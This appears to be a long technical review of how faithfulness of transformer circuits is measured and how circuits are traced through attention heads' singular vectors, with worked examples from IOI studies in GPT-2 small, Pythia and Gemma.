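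Exact match is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer. This differs from the circuit's accuracy, because a model and a circuit that are each right on 90 percent of prompts could give different answers on as many as 20 percent. Exact match is the better test of an explanation, which should also cover the model's mistakes. Senthil Kumar tested how well circuits predict the original model's errors, and in 10 of 11 settings the condensed circuits did better than ordinary circuits with the same number of edges.

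*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Because the ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's varies across prompts, the score also depends on whether the ratio is taken before or after averaging. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the ratio of the averages is 100 percent, but the average of the two ratios is 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages, which gives the lower figure for their circuit too.

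### Measuring a curve instead of a point

Most automatic methods rank the edges and keep those above a cut-off. Each cut-off gives a circuit of a different size, and the choice can decide which of two methods looks better. The benchmark paper by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), *MIB*, therefore scores the whole curve. If f(k) is the faithfulness ratio of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, then

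```
CPR = integral from 0 to 1 of  f(k) dk
CMD = integral from 0 to 1 of  |1 − f(k)| dk
```

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. A curve that sits at 1.5 for half the range and 0.5 for the other half has a CPR of 1.0, the same as a curve that stays at 1, but its CMD is 0.5. CPR suits a search for parts that help the model do the task, while CMD suits a search for everything that affects the behaviour, including parts that make performance worse.

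The CPR and CMD reported for one method can describe different circuits. In the results that Arad and colleagues report for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, a combination of four methods has a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. These scores can't come from the same curve, because a curve with a CPR of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that methods rank edges by the absolute size of their scores for CMD. For CPR, it helps to keep the edges that support the answer and drop those that work against it, and the resulting circuits can have more than twice the model's logit difference.

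Curves are safer than a single chosen size because a researcher can't pick the point where a favoured method leads. But summarising a curve by its area gives more weight to large circuits. Mueller and colleagues measure ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, and join them with straight lines on a linear scale, so the stretch from 50 to 100 percent gets half of the weight. Randomly ranked edges get a CMD of 0.75 in GPT-2 small, the same as a method that recovers nothing up to 50 percent and everything at 100. Most published circuits contain less than 10 percent of the edges, and results in that range can change the total by only about 0.1 as long as faithfulness stays between 0 and 1.

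*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) shows that the area and the thresholds can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Elimadi made both models by further training the same copy of GPT-2 small. One received ordinary training, while the other was also trained with adversarial changes to its token embeddings, which are small shifts calculated to raise its error. Both solved more than 99 percent of IOI prompts. Elimadi then used an attribution method to rank the 32,491 edges and recorded the first tested size at which the circuit reached each level of faithfulness.

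| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Edges for 70% faithfulness | 512 | 1,000 |
| Edges for 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Edges for 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Edges for 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Edges for 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| Area under the curve | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The ordinary model has the more compact circuit when measured by area, but at the 95 percent threshold its circuit is eight times larger than the adversarially trained model's and takes up about half of the graph. The area measure favors the ordinary model because it leads between roughly 64 and 512 edges, where neither circuit works well. The ties at 80 and 85 percent may hide small differences because the tested sizes are far apart, but the gap at 95 percent appeared with all four adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's robustness checks, and with a second set of training text.

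The 26 heads reach 87 percent faithfulness, just below the range where the last few points required a much larger circuit in Elimadi's ordinary model. A subspace circuit at 95 percent could therefore be several times larger than a component circuit at 87 percent and still be smaller than a component circuit at 95 percent. The two kinds of circuit should be compared at the same faithfulness, preferably at several levels.

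Any problem with how size is measured also affects the curve. The same singular directions can count as 1 percent or 12 percent of the edges, depending on whether the weighted edge count is divided by 768 or by 64. Dividing by 64 instead of 768 would stretch the steep part of the curve and change both areas, even though the circuit is the same.

### The score depends on the replacement

Miller and colleagues kept the published IOI circuit and changed only how they tested its faithfulness. The original score was 87 percent. Their scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 percent, depending on the replacement values, whether they ablated nodes or edges, and whether the circuit specified token positions. Replacing activations with those from one other prompt (resample ablation) gave lower scores than replacing them with a mean. Computing the mean over more prompts raised the score.

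These differences reflect more than noise, as a toy case in the same paper shows. A tiny transformer, compiled from a written program, reports the fraction of letters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Under resample ablation the circuit doesn't need this edge, because the replacement contains the same positions. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the circuit needs the edge. Similarly, on IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation takes that behavior as given and tests only which name the model outputs.

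Later work has confirmed the dependence in other settings. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one, to test whether the ranking would pick out the backup heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 when zeros replaced the ablated activations, 0.69 with resampled activations and 0.75 with means. A ranking based on ablating heads together stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 for every replacement, so part of the instability comes from testing one head at a time. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) holds its sets of heads fixed and reports how their effect varies across removal and two directions of patching.

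There is no general way to convert scores from one ablation method to another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but that mean ablation led to much more complete circuits. By contrast, Miller and colleagues had earlier found that activation patching gave lower scores than mean ablation on IOI.

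The search for a circuit and the test of it also have to replace activations in the same way. In *MIB*, the test replaces activations with those from a counterfactual prompt. Mueller and colleagues used one attribution method to find IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement. The CMD was 0.03 when the search used counterfactual activations, 0.29 when it used means and 0.30 when it used optimal ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes optimal ablation as replacement with a constant chosen to keep the model's loss as low as possible. Wang and colleagues searched for the heads in their circuit by inserting activations from individual prompts with three unrelated names, then tested the finished circuit with means over such prompts. Ahmad and colleagues trained their masks with activations from corrupted prompts. A single test for both circuits could favour the one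 whose search used a replacement more like the test's.

### How to ablate a subspace

The rule for ablating one direction extends to a subspace of several. Let a be a head's output vector at one token position and a′ its replacement. Let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, and let P = U U^T be the matrix that projects onto it. The procedure has three steps:

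1. Project the activation to get the part inside the subspace, P a.
2. Project the replacement in the same way to get P a′. The replacement can come from a counterfactual prompt or be a mean.
3. Subtract the first part and add the second, leaving the rest of a alone.

```
ablate the subspace:           a_new = a − P a + P a′
keep only the subspace:        a_new = P a + a′ − P a′
```

The first line tests completeness, because it takes away the circuit's directions. The second tests faithfulness, because it keeps them and replaces everything else.

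In a two-dimensional example, the activation is a = (5, 0), its replacement is a′ = (0, 5) and the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation extends 3 units along this direction and the replacement 4 units, so P a = (1.8, 2.4) and P a′ = (2.4, 3.2). Ablating the subspace gives (5.6, 0.8), keeping only the subspace gives (−0.6, 4.2), and ablating the whole component would give (0, 5). For learned subspaces, Mueller and colleagues describe the same operation as rotating the vector so that the chosen directions become coordinates, swapping those coordinates and rotating back.

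The projection is simple for singular directions because the OV terms of a head write along perpendicular directions. A QK term has no output vector to project, so a researcher deletes its product from the attention score or calculates it from another prompt. Ahmad and colleagues' masks scale the QK terms down without using corrupted activations. Their circuit therefore combines something close to zero ablation in the QK matrices with counterfactual ablation elsewhere, a combination that no test of whole heads reproduces exactly.

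Mueller and colleagues prefer counterfactual activations because a component then only takes values it would actually produce. That holds when a whole head is replaced, but it may not hold when only part of its activation is. The vector (5.6, 0.8) above comes partly from one prompt and partly from another, and perhaps no prompt would produce it. Such mixtures can yield false positives, where a subspace passes the test although the model doesn't normally use it.

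### What remains in the empty circuit

The ratio formulas need m(∅), the metric's value for the empty circuit, which depends on which units the researcher allows to be ablated. If the units are heads, evaluating the empty circuit means replacing the entire output of every head. The result is the same if the units are all 64 OV directions of every head, because those directions span everything the head can write. But if the units are a few learned subspaces of five dimensions each, ablating all of them leaves the rest of every activation as it was on the original prompt, and the model may still do much of the task.

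Continue the earlier example, where the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 2.9 and the empty circuit 0.5. Suppose that ablating every candidate subspace only brings the model down to 2.0. There are now two possible scores for the same behaviour:

```
baseline with whole components ablated:   (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.80
baseline with candidate subspaces only:   (2.9 − 2.0) / (3.5 − 2.0) = 0.60
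```

On the first baseline, a subspace circuit with no directions would score (2.0 − 0.5) / 3.0, or 0.50, because half of the behaviour would run through unablated parts of the activations. The second baseline removes the credit for that half, but its scores then describe only the rest of the behaviour and aren't comparable with those of a head circuit.

The cleaner solution is to choose both circuits from the same set of activations and ablate everything in that set outside the circuit. For the subspace circuit, this includes the unused directions within heads that it partly keeps. Both circuits then have the same empty circuit and the same denominator. If the MLP layers run normally in one test, as they did for the 26 heads, they have to run normally in the other.

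Under these conditions both tests are harder for the subspace circuit. Suppose name mover 9.9 wrote the name along two directions and the subspace circuit listed only one. Keeping only the listed direction would lose part of the signal and lower faithfulness. Ablating it would leave the other copy in place and make completeness worse. A component circuit that lists 9.9 keeps both copies in the first test and removes both in the second, so it does well in each even if no one knows which directions carry the name.

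Tests of small subspaces also need a comparison with random subspaces of the same size. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, a random five-dimensional subspace holds on average 5/768, or about 0.7 percent, of a vector's squared length, so replacing that part of the vector will hardly ever change the output. A researcher therefore learns very little from ablating a handful of directions outside the circuit and seeing the behaviour survive.

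### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish two ways to test a circuit's list of edges. Edge-level evaluation passes original activations only along the listed edges. Source-level evaluation passes them along every outgoing edge of any node with at least one listed edge. Source-level evaluation is more lenient, and they describe it as the usual practice.

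The researchers tested the difference on a copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and should then produce the target. The researchers used words from four frequency bands plus a mixed control group, and drew three datasets for each of these five conditions. They then ran an automatic search on every dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. For each model, they also formed a core from the edges that appeared in all five conditions. Testing this core at source level instead of edge level raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. The core is an incomplete circuit, but source-level testing made it look nearly sufficient by restoring edges that the search had not selected.

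The full circuits performed well at edge level and were surprisingly interchangeable. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges recurred in all three searches for the same frequency band. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on another draw's test data as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Edges found in only one band also helped the other bands almost as much as their own. Circuits transferred less evenly between bands. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92 percent accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 72 percent on rarer words, probably because the circuits for rare words were larger.

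Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44 percent or less, so each one passed a completeness test as well. Good scores on both tests therefore don't identify a unique circuit. A subspace circuit and a component circuit that list different parts may still describe the same mechanism, and another search could find a circuit of a different size. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't examine directions inside components, so we don't yet know whether circuits that look interchangeable at the level of edges also carry the same signals.

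Edge-level scores can also be higher than node-level scores. Miller and colleagues got a higher score for the IOI circuit when they tested its edges instead of its nodes, and the median was well over 100 percent when they also specified positions. Their score is based on logit difference, which can exceed 100 percent, unlike the accuracy used for the lower edge-level result. Source-level testing may also restore edges that feed the negative name movers.

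For subspace edges, the distinction needs one more level. In Senthil Kumar's notation, each edge from a writer w to a reader r has a gate z that is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. Replacing the gate with a projection gives the test that a subspace edge requires:

```
whole edges:      input to r = sum over w of  z a_w + (1 − z) a′_w
subspace edges:   input to r = sum over w of  P a_w + (I − P) a′_w
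```

Here I is the identity matrix, and each edge has its own P. An edge is fully open when P = I and closed when P = 0.

Merullo and colleagues claim that S-inhibition head 8.6 communicates with name mover 9.9 along a single direction. A source-level test would send the original output of 8.6 to every later component. An edge-level test would send it only to 9.9, but still in all 64 dimensions. Both tests could succeed even if the single direction carried nothing, because the other 63 could carry the signal. Only the second formula, with P projecting onto the one direction, tests whether that direction is sufficient.

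### Faithful to the output or to something inside

All the scores so far concern the model's output. A researcher can also test whether a few directions reproduce an internal quantity, such as how strongly a head attends to one token. The results of the two tests can differ, because the softmax and the copying step come between a head's attention scores and its output.

Edin and colleagues give an example in which a weight changes completely and the output doesn't change at all. A head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is

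```
0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
```

If a researcher ablates only the first attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when the researcher ablates both scores. A circuit that omits the directions producing the first score would therefore be perfectly faithful to the output but wrong about the first attention weight. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that it also drives the gradient of such a score towards zero, so gradient-based attribution methods will tend to miss the directions that produce the score.

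Adding the same number to every attention score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a singular direction can contribute heavily to a score without affecting where the head attends. A set of directions can also reproduce an attention weight exactly in a head that has no influence on the answer. Tracing methods that split attention scores into singular terms test their effect on attention first, so their results need a separate test on the output.

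A third kind of test checks whether a subspace holds a particular variable. Mueller and colleagues insert the subspace's value from one prompt into the model's run on another and check whether the answer changes as a simple hypothesis predicts. For addition, the hypothesis may be that the subspace stores the carried 1. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so inserting the value from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the prediction holds. A subspace could score 100 percent and still be a small part of the circuit, because the rest of the model keeps running on the original prompt.

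## What do circuits traced through attention heads' singular vectors show?

To describe an edge between two attention heads as a single direction, researchers must find that direction among the dozens that one head writes and the other reads. One line of work finds it with the singular value decomposition of the heads' own matrices, which requires no trained masks or dictionary. The earliest version was mainly an analysis of the weights. Later versions trace a separate circuit for each prompt, and some of those circuits are small enough to draw on one page.

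### Looking for connections in the weights

Merullo and colleagues write the composition score between an early head and a later one as

```
CS(W_1, W_2) = ||W_1 W_2|| / ( ||W_1|| × ||W_2|| )
```

Here ||W|| is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and activations are row vectors. W_1 is the early head's OV matrix. W_2 is the later head's QK matrix if the early head affects where the later head attends, or its OV matrix if the early head affects what the later head copies.

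On whole matrices, the score tends to hide a connection that uses only one direction. Because the terms of an SVD are perpendicular to each other, the squared score of a whole OV matrix is a weighted average of the squared scores of its terms:

```
CS(W_1, W_2)^2 = sum of s_i^2 CS(term i, W_2)^2 / sum of s_i^2
```

If a head has 64 terms of equal strength, of which 63 score 0.04 and one scores 0.16, the whole head scores 0.044. The one high-scoring channel scores four times as high as any other in the head but raises the total by only about a tenth, which is easy to miss among the ordinary differences between heads.

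Such a channel is obvious when the terms are scored separately. Term 2 of S-inhibition head 8.6, written 8.6.2, scores five standard deviations above the others. If the 64 scores were normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average by chance, so selecting the highest score doesn't explain the gap. The other three S-inhibition heads also have one dominant term each when scored with name mover head 9.9. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connects to the S-inhibition heads through two terms. But Merullo and colleagues found no low-rank channel for key composition, in which a previous-token head writes what an induction head later reads through its keys, so some edges between heads may not be low-rank.

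To check that the channels matter, the researchers set one singular value at a time to zero and measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. Deleting the term with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 percent, though editing head 7.3 alone had little effect. That drop is substantial for one term out of 64 in one of the four heads that send the signal, but most of the inhibition remains after each deletion.

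The researchers scaled 8.10.1, one of the terms of attention head 8.10, by moving the head's output along the line that the term writes. The replacement output contained nothing taken from the names in the prompt. Scaling the term down increased inhibition when the wrong name came first and decreased it when the right name came first. Scaling it up did the opposite. Scaling random heads, or terms outside the channels, did not have this effect.

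Merullo and colleagues found the same mechanism in a different task, which required GPT-2 small to recall an item from a list. They found a three-dimensional subspace that indexes the items by position, and argue that long lists crowd it. Intervening on the mechanism often improved accuracy by more than 20 percent. This is better evidence than another IOI score would be, because they used a mechanism found on one task to explain and repair failures on another.

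This approach has two limits. Merullo and colleagues started from pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had already connected, and worked backwards to find the directions. They also measured most of the effects in the attention of one name mover head, not in the model's answer.

### Splitting one attention score

A composition score is the same for every prompt, but a head may use different directions on different prompts. Franco and Crovella therefore split the score that a head computes for two particular tokens:

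```
score(i, j) = sum over k of  (x_i·u_k) s_k (v_k·x_j)
```

Their hypothesis, sparse attention decomposition, is that a few terms carry the score when a head responds to a few features.

The method treats the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. Suppose a head had only six terms, with values 6, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.8 and −1.2. The last four add up to −0.5, and adding the 4 would make the sum positive, so the signal consists of the 6 and the 4. Together they come to 10, slightly more than the full score of 9.5. The rule keeps only positive terms, so it can't represent a direction that lowers the score.

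Most earlier heads write at least something into the space that a later head reads, so a list of every contributor would include nearly all of them. Searching only along the signal directions narrows that list. Franco and Crovella traced 256 IOI prompts this way. They counted a head as active only when it gave more than half its attention to one token other than the first, and they left out the MLP layers.

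A high score doesn't guarantee that a head attends to a token, because the softmax function compares it with the scores of all the others. In their next paper, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, took the competition into account. As Franco and Crovella explain in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the method, attention-causal communication (ACC) looks for the smallest subspace, and the smallest set of earlier components writing into it, without which the head would not have attended to the token. They replaced the softmax with a linear stand-in called relative attention:

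```
relative attention on s = score(d, s) − average score(d, j) of the other tokens j
```

Here d is the position of the attending token, so it can attend to d tokens. If the head gives token s more than an equal share of attention, 1/d, relative attention is positive. So removing enough signal to reduce relative attention to zero also reduces the attention weight to 1/d or less.

The guarantee only holds in that direction, and it makes ACC remove too much. If three tokens have scores of 4, 3 and −10, the head gives the first token 73 percent of its attention. Lowering that token's score by 1.7 would reduce its attention to a third of the total. But its relative attention is 4 − (3 − 10)/2 = 7.5, so ACC has to account for a drop of 7.5 and will collect signals that the head didn't need.

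ACC also revealed signals that have little to do with any task. When a head has nothing useful to attend to, it often attends to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Franco and Crovella traced this pattern to what they call control signals, which the attended token carries in GPT-2 small and the attending token carries in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google.

### ACC++ step by step

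Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced the linear stand-in with the actual attention weight. Their method, ACC++, has four steps:

1. Choose a head, the token that attends and the token it attends to. Then choose which side to search: the vector of the attending token (the destination), or the vectors of all the tokens that compete for its attention (the sources).
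2. List the candidate signals. Each candidate is what one earlier component wrote along one of the head's 64 QK directions. For name mover 9.9, the embeddings and the 117 heads and MLP layers before it give about 7,500 candidates.
3. Score every candidate by how much it contributes to the attention weight, using integrated gradients. This method adds up a candidate's influence while all the scores grow from zero to their real values.
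4. Remove the highest-scoring candidates one by one, recalculating the attention weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges of the circuit.

The third step is where ACC++ accounts for competition between tokens. Let C_ij be the amount that candidate i adds to the score of token j, and let p_j(t) be the attention on token j after all the scores are multiplied by t. For the chosen token s, candidate i receives

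```
IG_i = integral from 0 to 1 of  p_s(t) × ( C_is − sum over j of C_ij p_j(t) ) dt
```

The bracketed term is the candidate's support for token s minus its average support for all tokens. A candidate that raises every score equally gets an attribution of zero, as it should. The attributions of all candidates sum to the actual attention weight minus 1/d.

A small example shows what the last step keeps. Three candidates contribute to the scores of three tokens, of which the first is "Mary":

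| Candidate | "Mary" | "John" | "store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total score | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With all three candidates present, the head gives "Mary" 96 percent of its attention. Removing A lowers this to 58 percent. If the threshold is 60 percent, the search stops there and the circuit gets one edge. Candidate C also favours "Mary" but does not appear in the circuit. The edges are thus signals whose joint removal lowers the attention below the threshold, and they may be only some of the signals that produced it. They may not be the smallest such set, because the search ranks the candidates once and never updates the ranking.

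The threshold in the IOI experiments is 2.5/d, or about 16 percent for the last token of a 16-token prompt. Franco and colleagues chose it by plotting attention weights multiplied by d, which showed a bend between 1.5 and 2.5 in all three models they studied. A lower threshold produces larger circuits. Franco and colleagues leave the threshold's effect in other settings as an open question.

Franco and colleagues build a circuit for a whole prompt backwards from the answer. They start with the components that directly affect the output score of the correct name, run ACC++ on each attention head among them, and repeat the process on the heads this finds. The method needs no counterfactual prompt, and one forward pass supplies all the activations. However, every edge ends at a head's attention. The circuit shows why head 9.9 attends to "Mary", but it doesn't trace what reaches an MLP layer,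 or use the singular directions of a head's OV matrix to trace where the content it copies came from.

Pythia and Gemma encode position by rotating queries and keys, so a head's effective QK matrix depends on the distance between two tokens. ACC used position-specific matrices for such models. ACC++ instead applies the rotations to the inputs, which leaves one QK matrix and one fixed list of directions per head. A direction that occurs at several positions in the prompt can therefore be counted as the same direction.

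### How small the circuits are

Changing the objective made the circuits much smaller. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit shrank from 205 nodes and 639 edges under ACC to 85 nodes and 154 edges under ACC++. In Gemma-2 2B, the number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215. Most of the signals that ACC++ selects use just one direction, across all three models (GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M) and all three tasks (IOI, greater-than and gendered pronouns).

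These figures can't be compared directly with 26 heads. GPT-2 small has only 156 components, so a circuit with 205 nodes must include some of them more than once. One head can appear several times because a node in these traces is a head at a particular pair of tokens. ACC++ narrows what passes between two heads, but its nodes are still whole components, so it belongs with the circuits that have subspaces as edges.

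Part of the reduction comes from an easier target. ACC removes enough signal to guarantee that attention falls to an equal share or less, while ACC++ stops at two and a half times an equal share. In the example with scores of 4, 3 and −10, ACC's objective required a drop more than four times as large as necessary. Removing that excess is an improvement, but it means that a circuit with a quarter of the edges doesn't necessarily explain the model better.

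The early stop also makes single directions more common. If a component sends a signal along three directions and removing the strongest is enough to push the attention below the threshold, the circuit includes only that direction. That direction was necessary to keep the attention above the threshold, given everything removed before it, but it carries only part of the signal.

### Different prompts, different circuits

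The most informative result is that circuits for different prompts form groups, which are sharpest when each edge is labelled with the singular direction it uses. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, half with the right name first and half with the wrong name first. They traced a circuit for every prompt that each model answered correctly, then compared the circuits by Jaccard distance, the share of two circuits' combined items that appear in only one of them. They used nodes, plain edges and labelled edges as the items. The groups were weaker with nodes or plain edges, so a component circuit would have blurred them.

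In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups based on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped by the wording of the template instead. Gemma-2 2B showed only a weak pattern, and two prompts from the same template had circuits about as different as two prompts drawn from the whole set. A single Gemma circuit for the whole task would therefore probably need many more edges than the average of 215.

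The researchers picked the most typical circuit in each GPT-2 family and compared the signals reaching each head. Name mover 9.9 has the same role in both circuits, but its input signals in one point nearly opposite to those in the other, with a negative cosine similarity. When the right name comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token. When the right name comes first, 9.9 uses more general signals of parallel structure to locate it.

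Some of the difference between the two families could be a single position variable with its sign reversed, like the one that term 8.10.1 carries. But a change of sign can't explain all of it, because the clustering ignored sign and different heads mark the right name in the two typical circuits. Head 5.9, however, receives almost identical signals in both.

### Can people read the signals?

To describe each signal, Franco and colleagues searched a sample of the Pile, a large collection of text, for pairs of tokens that strongly activate it. A signal gives only one side of an attention score, so they paired it with the direction on the other side that would raise the score most. A language model then proposed a short description, and a language-model judge applied it to a mix of strongly activating and random examples.

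A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for the strong examples than for the random ones, after a correction for testing many signals.

| Model | Signals judged interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 63% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M | 50% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
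| Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Earlier work reported a median accuracy of 0.76 for features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into readable parts. In GPT-2 small, the singular directions come fairly close to that without any additional training.

Passing the test is a modest achievement because, as the researchers acknowledge, the test separates signal from noise but does not measure the quality of the description. In Gemma, the judge recognised most of the strong examples but also accepted many random ones, as one would expect with a vague description. Several labels in the GPT-2 circuits are vague, such as "corresponding tokens in parallel structures". More than two thirds of Gemma's signals failed even this test. A failed signal can still be identified by its head and number, which take bits to specify, but these do not tell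 the reader what the signal means.

The search for examples also favours signals that directly support attention to a token. A signal that works by suppressing a rival token tends to look uninterpretable, even though ACC++ accounts for rival tokens when selecting signals.

### What the tests measure

ACC and ACC++ both check their circuits against published ones. Precision is the share of the traced parts that also appear in the reference circuit, and recall is the share of the reference circuit that the trace recovers. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

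```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

ACC++'s smaller circuits agree with the published ones about as well as ACC's larger circuits do on this measure. Franco and colleagues report results comparable to those of methods that patch activations.

However, a trace's agreement with a published circuit doesn't measure its faithfulness. Suppose the reference is the full list of 26 IOI heads. Eight of those are backup name movers, which a trace of the undisturbed model could correctly leave out. If the trace found exactly the other 18 heads, its precision would be 1, its recall 0.69 and its F1 score 0.82, even though it had made no mistake about the run it traced. Finding a head that the original researchers had missed would also lower its score. And because the published circuit consists of heads, a method that chose the right heads but random directions would score as well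 as one that found the right directions.

In Franco and colleagues' ablation experiments, removing or boosting the signals that ACC++ had found changed IOI performance substantially. Removing or boosting random signals had much less effect. The edits hardly changed the residual-stream vectors, with a cosine similarity near 1 between the versions before and after, so it is unlikely that the edits worked merely by pushing the model into a state it never normally enters.

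So the signals affect the answer, not just the attention weights that ACC++ used to select them. Removing a signal shows that it matters, but not how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. Franco and colleagues report no faithfulness ratio for these circuits, so readers cannot place the 154 edges beside the 26 heads on a curve of size against faithfulness. They also traced only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the circuits do not explain its mistakes.

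### Why singular vectors might line up with features

All of these methods depend on singular vectors being the right directions to examine. That isn't obvious, because the singular vectors on each side of a matrix must be perpendicular, while a model may store more features than it has dimensions, in which case the features can't all be perpendicular. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) looked for a reason why singular vectors would match features.

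In a toy model where every feature is known, the model stores 20 features in 10 dimensions and has to reconstruct which ones are present. One attention head must attend from one token to another when the attending token contains feature 0 and the attended token contains feature 1. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value. Its first singular vector on the attending side pointed along feature 0, and the one on the attended side pointed along feature 1. Every other feature had become perpendicular to these two, which reduces interference when the model reconstructs its input.

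The alignment also held in a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect. All the relevant features lined up with singular vectors, and more important pairs had larger singular values. In a smaller run, the most important pair aligned first during training.

A theorem in the paper states the condition for one pair. Let the columns of X be the features that can occur in the attending token, and let x_1 be the one that the head has to detect. After training, the matrix has rank 1, and its singular vector on that side is

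```
u_1 proportional to (X X^T)^(-1) x_1
```

If the features spread equally in all directions, X X^T is a multiple of the identity matrix and u_1 points exactly along x_1. Otherwise, u_1 can tilt away from x_1. For example, with two features in two dimensions, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives u_1 = (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with x_1 and is perpendicular to x_2. The head has learned a direction that detects x_1 without responding to x_2. This direction is useful for reading the feature, but the model wrote the feature along x_1.

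Features in real models are not evenly spread. Franco and colleagues estimated this unevenness in GPT-2, using sparse-autoencoder features as a stand-in, and imposed a similar degree of it on the toy model. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. At 0.75, a singular vector captures 56 percent of the feature's squared length, so even with good alignment, a sizeable part of the feature lies outside the direction that a circuit would list.

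Nobody can compare singular vectors with the true features of a language model, because those are unknown. The theory does make a prediction that researchers can test. If the vectors align with features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should dominate the attention score. The researchers followed Pythia-160M through its training and measured this in the heads of its IOI circuit with

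```
S = (average of |v_k|)^2 / average of v_k^2
```

where v_k is the contribution of direction k to relative attention. S is 1 when all the contributions are the same size and 1/64 when only one of 64 is nonzero. It fell during training, and by the end one to four directions were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention. The researchers then rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, and the fall in S disappeared. The particular directions therefore matter, and a few large singular values would not produce the same result.

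The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. A low-rank approximation that keeps only the largest singular values could therefore discard the directions a task depends on. Any method that selects directions has to use activations or the effect on the model's behaviour as well as the weights.

### Where the alignment breaks down

The toy results apply most clearly when a head has at least as many dimensions as features it needs to detect. When there were more features than dimensions, most singular vectors in the toy model still lined up with a feature, but the less important features tended to share singular vectors. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 directions and has to process all the text the model reads, so it could well have more features to detect than dimensions. A direction selected on IOI prompts might then represent several features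 that other prompts would separate. Some Pythia heads never developed a sparse decomposition, possibly because they respond to many features at once.

Unevenness may also have a stronger effect in real models than in the toy one. Many features in a language model point partly in a common direction, and a singular vector could align with that direction instead of with any one feature. Franco and colleagues raise this possibility, but they count the readable labels from earlier studies as evidence that many singular vectors avoid the problem. Their argument for the method is therefore no stronger than the support those labels provide.

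The theory also covers only a single head, but in real models different heads sometimes have nearly identical singular vectors, as the control signals show. Some mechanisms, such as the previous-token function that Bushnaq and colleagues found, are also spread over several heads.

The theorems apply only to QK matrices. Merullo and colleagues' best-known channel, 8.6.2, is a term of an OV matrix, and the masks of Ahmad and colleagues cover OV and MLP matrices too. An OV matrix has no softmax comparing tokens and no pair of features to match, so the argument for alignment doesn't apply to it. For those matrices, the case for singular vectors rests on experimental results such as the 7 to 14 percent drop in inhibition.

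## Does keeping a few singular directions beat keeping a few heads?

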